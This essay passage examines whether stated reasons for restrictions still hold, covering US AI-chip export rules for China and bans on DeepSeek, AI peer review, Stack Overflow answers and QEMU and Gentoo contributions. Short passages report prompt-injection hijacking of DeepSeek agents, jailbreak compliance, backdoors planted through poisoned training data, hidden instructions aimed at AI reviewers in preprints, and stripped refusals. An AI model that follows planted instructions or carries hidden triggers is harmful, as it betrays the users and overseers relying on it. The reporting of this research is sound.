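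BIS treated the weapons as part of the military modernization, so those two grounds overlap. The human rights ground is more distinct, because it concerns harm to people in China and would remain even if the Chinese army stopped pursuing AI. Officials also stressed different grounds. In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke only of keeping technology from China's military, intelligence and security services, while Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler mentioned surveillance before the military. BIS did not say whether any one ground would have been enough to justify the controls.

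Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. BIS did not list this aim among its grounds, although Sullivan had stated it publicly.

Critics thought the real purpose of the restrictions was to preserve the United States' technological lead. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of protecting its technological hegemony. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote that Washington was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied in April 2023 that the government wanted an economic advantage or meant to stifle China's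 modernization.

The restriction applied to a Chinese carmaker as well as a weapons laboratory, which gives the critics some support. But BIS explained this breadth by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry and makes it hard to know where a product will end up. A government worried only about weapons might therefore still have restricted sales to the whole country.

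BIS extended the restriction in October 2023, after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China that fell just outside the 2022 limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that BIS described the extension as closing loopholes and still referred to chips critical for military advantage.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

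Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 there. According to Nvidia's securities filing, officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses after all, although the chip had not changed in the preceding three months. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

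Taking a share of the revenue does not prevent a chip from being used in a supercomputer. Officials also argued that the H20 was an old design and that the Chinese company Huawei already sold comparable chips. These points could be a reason to think the danger had lapsed, but they had been about as true in April. The administration seems to have decided that trade and market share mattered more than the risk it had cited, much as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons.

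On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China and the government would take 25 percent. The same day, the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of smuggling H200s and similar chips to China. A federal prosecutor called the chips "integral to modern military applications", so at least part of the government evidently still saw a military reason to restrict them.

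### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips that fell below two limits and that Americans could already buy.

One limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000. To calculate TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

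$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

By the same calculation, the H20 scores about 2,400. The 2022 rule set a threshold of 4,800 on an almost identical measure, so the H200 scores more than three times the level at which BIS then considered chips too dangerous to sell. The other limit is on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, which must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

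An exporter must also meet several conditions:

- **American supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- **A cap on volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured by processing performance, may not exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received of the same chip since it went on sale.
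- **Users.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and names any customers in China and seven other places who will use them remotely.
- **Independent testing.** An American laboratory with no stake in the deal checks a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' specifications.

The cap is high for a chip that has sold well in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000. Each model has its own cap, so AMD's sales to China do not count against Nvidia's. But the cap for the H200 will stop growing when American customers stop buying it.

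The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on the same class of chips when it issued the rule. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips, but the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the country for testing, and they incur a 25 percent import tariff before they go to China. Trump exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for other countries.

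This arrangement is easier to defend legally than the revenue share of the previous August, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging for export licenses. BIS did not mention the tariff in its rule and said the tests were for verification. The tests do serve that purpose, because a seller could otherwise ship a stronger chip under a weaker one's name. But a laboratory in Taiwan could also have checked for that, and the chips would then not have incurred the tariff. It is reasonable to suspect that revenue influenced the design. If it did, BIS left out a known motive, since Trump had said openly that he wanted the money.

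### The 2022 and 2026 reasons compared

| Ground | October 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military modernization | A main reason to refuse sales | Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military use |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Part of the military ground | Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for these weapons |
| Human rights abuses | A reason to refuse sales | Not mentioned |
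| American technological superiority | In Sullivan's speech, but not among BIS's grounds | The main reason for the new policy |
| Supply for American customers | Not among BIS's grounds | A condition of every sale |

BIS only partly addressed the military reason for the restrictions. It relied on exporters to screen out military users, and did not argue that China's army had stopped using AI or that AI chips had become less useful to it. In 2022, BIS had doubted that such screening worked well, writing that military-civil fusion made restricted uses harder to identify, "thereby diminishing the effect of these existing controls". BIS wrote this to justify a control on Americans who help China manufacture chips, but a company selling finished chips has the same difficulty.

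The 2026 screening is stricter in one respect, because exporters must now collect information about who will use the chips. The older controls generally applied only if the seller knew about a forbidden use. Still, a laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 but not what its buyer will do with it. BIS did not explain why certificates would now work against military-civil fusion.

BIS dropped human rights as a reason for the restriction without comment. It did not claim that Chinese surveillance had decreased, and no condition of sale addresses police surveillance. Human rights concerns may still have some effect. Companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organizations, cannot receive or remotely use the chips, and the list includes several Chinese surveillance companies. In 2020, BIS also adopted a general policy of considering human rights when it reviews most license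 applications. But a surveillance company that is not on the list could meet every published condition. If human rights concerns were enough on their own to justify the restriction in 2022, it should have survived. Otherwise, BIS could have explained that they were not enough.

Technological superiority is the closest thing to a replacement rationale. Replacement rationales usually help keep a restriction, but BIS used this one to relax it. Sullivan had raised the same concern in 2022 as a reason to withhold chips. Both wanted an American lead, but they disagreed about whether selling chips would protect it.

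The change also affects which chips would count as dangerous. A chip that China could use to simulate a nuclear explosion is just as dangerous after Nvidia invents a better one, but if the danger is that China will catch up, an older chip becomes safer to sell whenever the United States moves ahead. By January 2026 Nvidia was selling a newer generation, Blackwell, which Trump had excluded from the deal. Allowing the H200 but not Blackwell comes close to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had rejected.

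Domestic supply is a newer reason in these rules, though the export law of 1979 explicitly allowed controls to protect the American economy from a drain of scarce materials. The 2018 Act does not list that purpose, so BIS described a loss of chips or factory capacity as a danger to national security. Shortly before, in 2025, the Senate had passed a version of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of that year's final defense bill.

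### Does selling chips to China make the United States safer?

BIS classified the January rule as one whose "primary direct benefit is to improve national security", which exempted it from an order on deregulation. That is a surprising description of a rule that makes it easier to sell powerful chips to a military rival, and BIS said little about how the rule would improve security.

Administration officials Sacks and Lutnick had argued elsewhere that Chinese companies should keep building their software around American chips. On this view, every sale deprives Huawei of a customer it needs in order to improve and helps Nvidia pay for its next design. A total ban would give Huawei an enormous protected market.

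Many members of Congress disagreed. When the administration allowed the H20, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned Lutnick that American chips would help train AI for China's military and censors. His objection included a version of the human rights reason that BIS later dropped. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the new policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable.

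Much of this dispute depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Chinese companies would buy everything Huawei produces and still want more, each H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, H200s would replace some of them. Huawei has had trouble making enough chips, which supports the critics' argument for now, although its output could grow.

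In 2025, China's government discouraged companies from buying the H20. That suggests it feared dependence on American chips, which supports Lutnick's theory about the value of such dependence. But the government's policy also makes that dependence less likely to develop.

Even if Lutnick is right, his argument addresses only the technological lead, since a weapons designer who depends on Nvidia can still design weapons. The administration could reply that the benefits outweigh this risk, especially if screening catches some military buyers. That defense would be coherent, but BIS would have to admit that the danger it cited in 2022 remains and that the government has chosen to accept more of it.

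### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data center in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips in Malaysia even though shipping those chips to Shanghai would have required a license.

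BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips in November. Exporters now need a license to ship these chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such companies after receiving the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case. It also added license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

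According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s in one data center. Data centers that operate as a unit count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them.

BIS made the rule effective on publication, November 19. Some press reports, including Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), wrongly said it would take effect in 90 days. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

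This rule returned to the military reason. BIS warned that China and other countries of concern could use advanced AI to develop conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It also listed cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, but not human rights. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online stores and social media companies because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Ten months after relaxing the restriction on chip sales, BIS again relied on the main danger it had cited in 2022, which is strong evidence that this reason had never lapsed.

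The two 2026 rules can be reconciled. The H200 was an older chip and came with conditions, whereas a Chinese company could rent the newest chips abroad without a license. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. His statement is consistent with selling the H200, which is no longer among the most advanced chips.

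The Commerce Department was also under political pressure to act. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal may explain the timing but cannot have been the original reason for the policy, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January.

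It is harder to say whose reasons these were. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Although the explanation carries the bureau's name, it is at most indirect evidence of what the bureau's officials thought.

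BIS also used the rule to repeal a restriction it had long since abandoned. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and called it necessary for national security. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies could not be sure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying that one of them, a 2023 license requirement for sales to Chinese companies located outside China, had been in force the whole time, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

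## What became of bans on AI tools in schools, offices, peer review and software projects?

BIS gave exporters long explanations for its restrictions, but schools, offices and online communities often explain their bans on AI tools in a paragraph or two written within weeks of a product's launch.

In March 2024 the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant, because the House's cybersecurity office thought it could leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The House lifted the ban once it was satisfied about where its data would go. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would offer Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff members, with stronger legal and data protections.

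### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

Many governments had a similar worry about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot suddenly became popular in January 2025. Taiwan was among the first to act, and its Ministry of Digital Affairs cited cross-border data transmission and possible information leaks in *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices a few days later. The order cited DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. South Korean ministries blocked the service the same week, and Fortune (2025) reported that officials there were also concerned about how it collected user data.

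This is a good reason to avoid the app, which sends whatever a user types to servers in China. But DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' *weights*, the numbers set during training. An agency can load the weights onto its own server and run the model there, without sending DeepSeek any data.

CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at a Czech university, points out that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless someone blocks its outside connections. These requests come from the software that runs the model, not from the weights themselves, and are more likely if the software gives the model tools for browsing the web. A network administrator can block them with ordinary firewall rules.

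Several governments wrote this distinction into their bans. The South Australian Government (2025) ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products but exempted open models that an agency runs on a government system with suitable precautions, provided the entire codebase is available for inspection. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* has the same exemption. The Czech government banned DeepSeek on state-owned devices in July 2025. That ban exempts local models that cannot communicate with the company's servers, according to NÚKIB (2025), the country's cybersecurity agency.

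The data reason did not lapse in these cases. DeepSeek had published the weights of its best-known model, R1, before any of these bans, so the reason never applied to a properly isolated copy. These governments restricted no more than their reason supported.

In its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), the Czech agency NÚKIB described the app's outdated encryption, its unencrypted transmission of some data, and a DeepSeek database that had exposed more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek could fix all of these problems, but not the agency's other main objection, which was that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. The agency said that a combination of findings had led to the warning, so it is unclear whether the security problems or the legal objection would have been enough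 alone.

It then mentioned that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government propaganda and refuse to discuss the events in Tiananmen Square, but called this concern "beyond the justification for this warning". The American cloning commission had similarly discussed harm to families without basing its ban on it. Leaving censorship out of the justification made the exemption for local models possible, since running a model locally does not remove its censorship.

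Three days after the digital ministry's announcement, Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, banned all government agencies from using DeepSeek. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that he cited information security and also raised possible copyright violations, ideological censorship and biased training data. He allowed public universities and research institutions to use DeepSeek with approval. His additional concerns apply even to a copy run locally, and because he raised them so early, nobody could reasonably say he invented them to save a failing ban.

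A privacy objection can also be resolved without changing the model. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from app stores in February 2025, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy practices. South Korean ministries could still bar their staff from using it, since a regulator protecting consumers may accept a risk that a defense ministry would not.

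### Reasons that apply to a local copy

The US Congress went further than the Czechs or Australians. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, bars any AI developed by DeepSeek from Defense Department systems and prohibits contractors from using it on Department contracts. Congress made no exception for local copies. The defense secretary may grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and essential functions. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, also in AGORA, covers the intelligence agencies' systems.

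Section 1532 gives no reason for the ban, though other parts of the government had already given several. So nobody can show from its text that the reason has lapsed, and a contractor who wants to run DeepSeek on an isolated server cannot tell which objection to answer.

Some reasons for bans concern the model's security. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and published the results in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with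 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These weaknesses come from how DeepSeek trained its models, so they remain when an agency downloads the weights. An agency that lets a model read incoming email should worry about hijacking in particular, because an attacker can put instructions in a message. Jailbreaks matter less in an office whose employees are not trying to misuse the model.

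But weak security is not a reason to ban Chinese models as such. FAR.AI found that some American models are easy to jailbreak too. A rule based on security would set a standard for every model, and DeepSeek could meet it by improving. The models CAISI tested are now old, yet in June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) was still repeating the hijacking figure, although it also argued that Chinese models were becoming more ideologically aligned with the Communist Party with every release.

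CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. This could mislead a diplomat asking about Taiwan, but someone sorting invoices probably would not notice. Other developers can change a model's political behavior if they have access to its weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship.

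An unknown flaw is harder to deal with. The Czech and Australian exemptions depend on someone being able to inspect the code, but a model's behavior comes mainly from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. War on the Rocks describes research showing that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can give a medium-sized model a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. The article presents this as a general problem with AI, since an attacker could also poison an American company's training data. The argument for treating Chinese models differently is that the Chinese government could order a developer to plant a backdoor.

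Testing cannot easily rule out a backdoor, because even a model that passes a thousand tests might have one that responds to an input nobody tried. If an agency bans Chinese models for this reason, the reason may therefore never lapse, even though the agency has no evidence that any particular model contains a backdoor. Exempting local copies means accepting this risk, and a government that considers it unacceptable should say so before someone asks to use a local copy.

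### The November 2026 House report

Congress returned to Chinese models in 2026, this time mainly because of private companies. On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on a seven-month investigation. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the report, which covers how companies acquire these models and whether American developers offer a good alternative.

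According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees conceded that the original argument about user data is much weaker when a model runs on American soil, because the data is then much less likely to go straight to China. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company's assistant and its guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

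The chairmen's main argument is about dependence. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026), they compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen argue that models may be worse in this respect because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

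DoorDash's experience only partly supports the argument. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops cooperating. By contrast, customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access within hours in June 2026 because of an order from their own government. Access to later versions is a stronger worry. The chairmen say that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that needs the next version could then have to accept terms it dislikes or rebuild its product.

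The committees also raised the problem of hidden behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says they cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A routine test of coding skill would probably miss this, because its prompts would not normally mention those topics. The finding does not show that anyone intended the flaw, but a company using such a model would be exposed to it either way.

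A ban on use is poorly suited to another of the chairmen's concerns. They reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Bot Mutiny adds that someone had reduced the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. This is alarming, but criminals can download the model whatever American companies do, so forbidding a federal contractor to use it would not make an attack less likely, although better defenses might.

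A different kind of objection is that a developer built its model by copying others. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from American models to train their own. If the accusation is right, keeping a downloaded model off the internet does not address the objection, which is to how the developer made the model. The accusation could justify refusing to buy from those companies, but it is not evidence that using their models is dangerous.

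Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and support an American alternative. The last proposal addresses dependence best, because companies would have less need for Chinese models if American developers offered open ones that were as good and as cheap. Dependence would then be a weaker reason for a ban.

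Dependence is not quite a replacement rationale for the 2025 bans, because the chairmen were proposing a new restriction, mostly for different users, and they do not speak for the governments that banned the app. Australia's Department of Home Affairs did not replace its reason either, and its *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* still listed the DeepSeek ban in 2026. In October 2025 the department also created a general list of prohibited products, citing "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", according to Cyber Daily. Even an isolated model could pose a threat of sabotage, so officials now have broader grounds if they ever want to restrict local copies.

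### Would a local model be acceptable in peer review?

In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyze grant applications or write critiques. Lauer, Constant and Wernimont (2023), three NIH officials, explained the rule in a post titled *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*. Applications contain unpublished ideas, and reviewers promise to keep them secret. A reviewer who pastes an application into an online chatbot cannot know who will see it or what the company will do with it.

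Running a model on the reviewer's own computer would remove most of the risk to confidentiality. If that were the only concern, NIH could allow local models, as the Czech government does. But the 2023 notice did not limit the ban to online tools, so it appears to cover models that run offline.

Such a broad rule can be defended on administrative grounds. NIH cannot easily check which program a reviewer used at home, and some reviewers might honestly think a tool was local when it was sending text elsewhere. NIH could solve this by running an approved model on its own servers. It would then have to decide whether it objected to AI reviews even when they were confidential.

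The officials objected that AI would homogenize the original thought that NIH values and that using it might even amount to plagiarism. NIH chooses reviewers for their individual expertise, so even a good critique is not what it asked for if it mostly reflects a model's assessment. *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* (Kaiser, 2023) also quotes Kim Eggleton, who led peer review at IOP Publishing, warning that nobody can be sure a reviewer understands or agrees with what an AI has written. Eggleton was discussing journals, but grant applicants have the same interest in a reviewer who can defend the decision.

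These objections apply more to a reviewer who asks a local model for a score than to one who asks it to correct the grammar of a finished critique, because the second reviewer has still made the judgment and can answer for it. If confidentiality stops being a reason for the ban, NIH will still have good grounds to ban asking for scores but weaker grounds to ban correcting grammar.

AI reviewers may also be open to manipulation. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. Such instructions could work on a local model as readily as on an online one. NIH did not rely on this risk in 2023, and a developer could reduce it, but it gives officials a newer reason for caution that does not depend on secrecy.

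### Stack Overflow after the answers improved

Moderators of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched it. They called the ban temporary. They said that too few of the answers were correct and that this was substantially harmful to the site (Candid.Technology, *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT*). Techyes (2022) quotes their fuller explanation that the answers were often wrong but looked good, and were "very easy to produce". Volunteers could not check them all.

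Later research supported the moderators on accuracy. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site and found that 52 percent contained incorrect information. Models have become far better at programming since then, which seems to weaken the case for the ban.

However, the moderators worried about both errors and volume, and better accuracy reduces only the errors. Suppose people post 100 AI answers a day and half are wrong. If only 5 percent are later wrong but people post 1,000 a day, volunteers still have 50 wrong answers to find. They also have to check ten times as many answers, and the remaining mistakes may be subtler. The ban loses this justification only when wrong answers become rare enough for the site to tolerate, or when the site can catch them without relying on volunteers' time.

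The moderators never excused an individual post because it was accurate. In 2022 they said they would punish users for posting ChatGPT's answers "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". That makes sense if moderators can check only a limited number of answers, because having to show that each one was wrong before removing it would require the work that the ban was meant to save.

Stack Overflow's rule has since become broader. A copy of its *Policy* (2026) from late July bans all use of generative AI in posts, including to reword an answer that a person wrote. Concern about errors can explain some of this, since a model may change the meaning of a sentence while tidying it, but it is a weak explanation for banning light edits to a correct answer. A rule against all AI text is simpler to state, and it spares moderators arguments about how much help was too much.

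Enforcement has been harder. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing most posts only on suspicion that AI had written them, because moderators were wrongly accusing people. Many moderators went on strike in June, and the two sides reached an agreement in August. AI writing gets even harder to detect as models improve, so the policy now relies a good deal on users' honesty.

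Stack Overflow also cited trust in its original guidance, saying that the community needed answers to reflect what users actually knew and could verify. That reason does not depend on a model's error rate. Readers can get a model's answer directly from the model, and may come to Stack Overflow because a person there has run the code. The argument is probably stronger now than in 2022 because nearly everyone has access to a chatbot.

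Stack Overflow benefits commercially from its AI ban, but there is no good evidence that this explains the ban. The site's owner agreed in 2024 to supply its content to Google and OpenAI, and human answers are presumably worth more to them than recycled AI text. However, moderators wrote the ban more than a year before those deals, and the company tried to soften enforcement in 2023.

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, citing harm to students' learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of its content. In May the chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy. He said the initial fear had overlooked how AI could help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He decided that these considerations mattered more than the original reasons for the ban, without showing that ChatGPT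 had become accurate or that students had stopped using it to avoid thinking.

### QEMU's one reason and Gentoo's three

The volunteer software projects QEMU and Gentoo adopted similar AI bans but recorded different reasons for them. QEMU is a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, and Gentoo is a version of the Linux operating system. Both depend on code contributed by outsiders.

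QEMU's June 2025 ban on AI-generated contributions rests on copyright and licensing. Every contributor must sign a Developer's Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. QEMU's maintainers argued that nobody could confidently sign this for AI output, because the law had not settled the copyright and license status of text from a model trained on other people's code. They therefore decline any contribution they believe contains AI-generated material. Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging, as long as its output does not end up in their code.

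Gentoo's governing council banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024. It recorded three concerns:

- **Copyright.** The law was unsettled, and a model might reproduce someone else's code.
- **Quality.** Models produced plausible nonsense, which volunteers would have to review.
- **Ethics.** Developers trained models on copyrighted work, used a great deal of energy and water, and helped spammers and scammers.

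Both projects also said what would make them reconsider. QEMU said its policy might evolve as the tools matured and the legal situation became clearer, and it offered exceptions to contributors who could show that a tool's output had a clear license. Gentoo's council said it could revisit the ban if someone made a case for a tool that did not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns. A tool that solved only one of these problems would not qualify, so the council seems to have considered each concern enough to keep the ban.

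Coding models have improved greatly since Gentoo and QEMU adopted their bans. This weakens Gentoo's concern about quality, though volunteers still have to review whatever people submit. It doesn't affect QEMU's stated reason, because excellent code can still have an unclear license. The improvement therefore gave neither project a reason to lift its ban under its own terms.

If courts and legislators established that contributors could safely license AI output, QEMU would have no stated reason left for its ban, and a maintainer who disliked AI code for another reason would have to raise it for the first time. Gentoo could keep its ban on ethical grounds without contradicting itself, but it would then have to defend a judgment about energy use and training data that many programmers do not share.

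The law has only partly moved in that direction. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not by itself give a person authorship of a model's output. In June a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use. A QEMU contributor still cannot tell from either decision whether a particular block of code copies somebody else's.

QEMU's reason also depends on how much legal risk the maintainers will accept. The Linux kernel project uses the same certificate, but its guidance allows AI-assisted code if a human reviews it, takes responsibility for it and signs off on it. A QEMU contributor could cite this as evidence that the certificate does not require a ban.

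It is easier to propose an exception to a ban that rests on one narrow reason. In September 2025 Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, suggested allowing AI for changes that involve no creative work, such as a mechanical edit repeated across many files. Copyright protects creative expression, so the legal worry is weaker for such changes. The same proposal would have been harder to make at Gentoo, where someone who objects to a model's energy use would object to a mechanical edit too. Gentoo showed little sign of softening in January 2026, when it said it planned to move its code mirrors away from GitHub, largely because GitHub kept pushing its Copilot assistant.

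Neither project had dropped its general ban by those dates, so the difference in their recorded reasons had affected the debate more than the outcome. That difference might matter more if the legal question were resolved.

### Reasons and outcomes

The table gives a date for each outcome because institutions can change these policies with little publicity. These selected cases cannot show how often bans are lifted, narrowed or kept. They are well documented partly because people argued about them, so a list like this is unlikely to include a school that quietly stopped enforcing its ban in 2024 or an office where people forgot the ban existed.

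| Ban | Original public reason | What changed or was missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools: ChatGPT | Harm to learning; unsafe or inaccurate content | The chancellor gave more weight to AI's benefits | Lifted, May 2023 |
| US House: Copilot | Data leaks to unapproved cloud services | Stronger data protections | Lifted, September 2025 |
| Czech, Victorian and South Australian governments: DeepSeek | Data exposed to the Chinese government | Isolated local copies send no data to DeepSeek | App banned and local copies exempt from the start, 2025 |
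| US Defense Department: DeepSeek | None in the statute | Congress made no exception for local copies | All DeepSeek models banned, with waivers, under the act for fiscal 2026 |
| NIH: AI in peer review | Confidentiality, with originality also mentioned | Local models can keep applications private | No exception for local models in the 2023 notice |
| Stack Overflow: AI answers | Frequent errors in large volumes | Models became more accurate | Kept and broadened, July 2026 |
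| QEMU: AI-written code | Unclear copyright and licensing | Better code did not settle the legal question | Kept, with an exception process, September 2025 |
| Gentoo: AI-assisted contributions | Copyright, quality and ethics | Quality improved; the other concerns remained | Kept, January 2026 |

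## May a restriction stand on a reason that was never stated?

Congress barred DeepSeek's models from Defense Department systems without giving a reason. A contractor who challenged the ban on that ground alone would almost certainly lose, because American courts do not require Congress to explain its laws. They expect much more explanation from government agencies and almost none from private companies.

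### Why laws outlive their reasons

According to an old legal maxim, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex*, a law ceases when its reason ceases. Judges have mostly applied it to rules that judges made. In *Funk v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court dropped a rule that barred wives from testifying for their husbands in federal criminal trials. Earlier courts had thought a wife had too much at stake to be believed. But by 1933 defendants could testify for themselves, and a defendant has even more at stake, so the Court saw no reason left for the rule.

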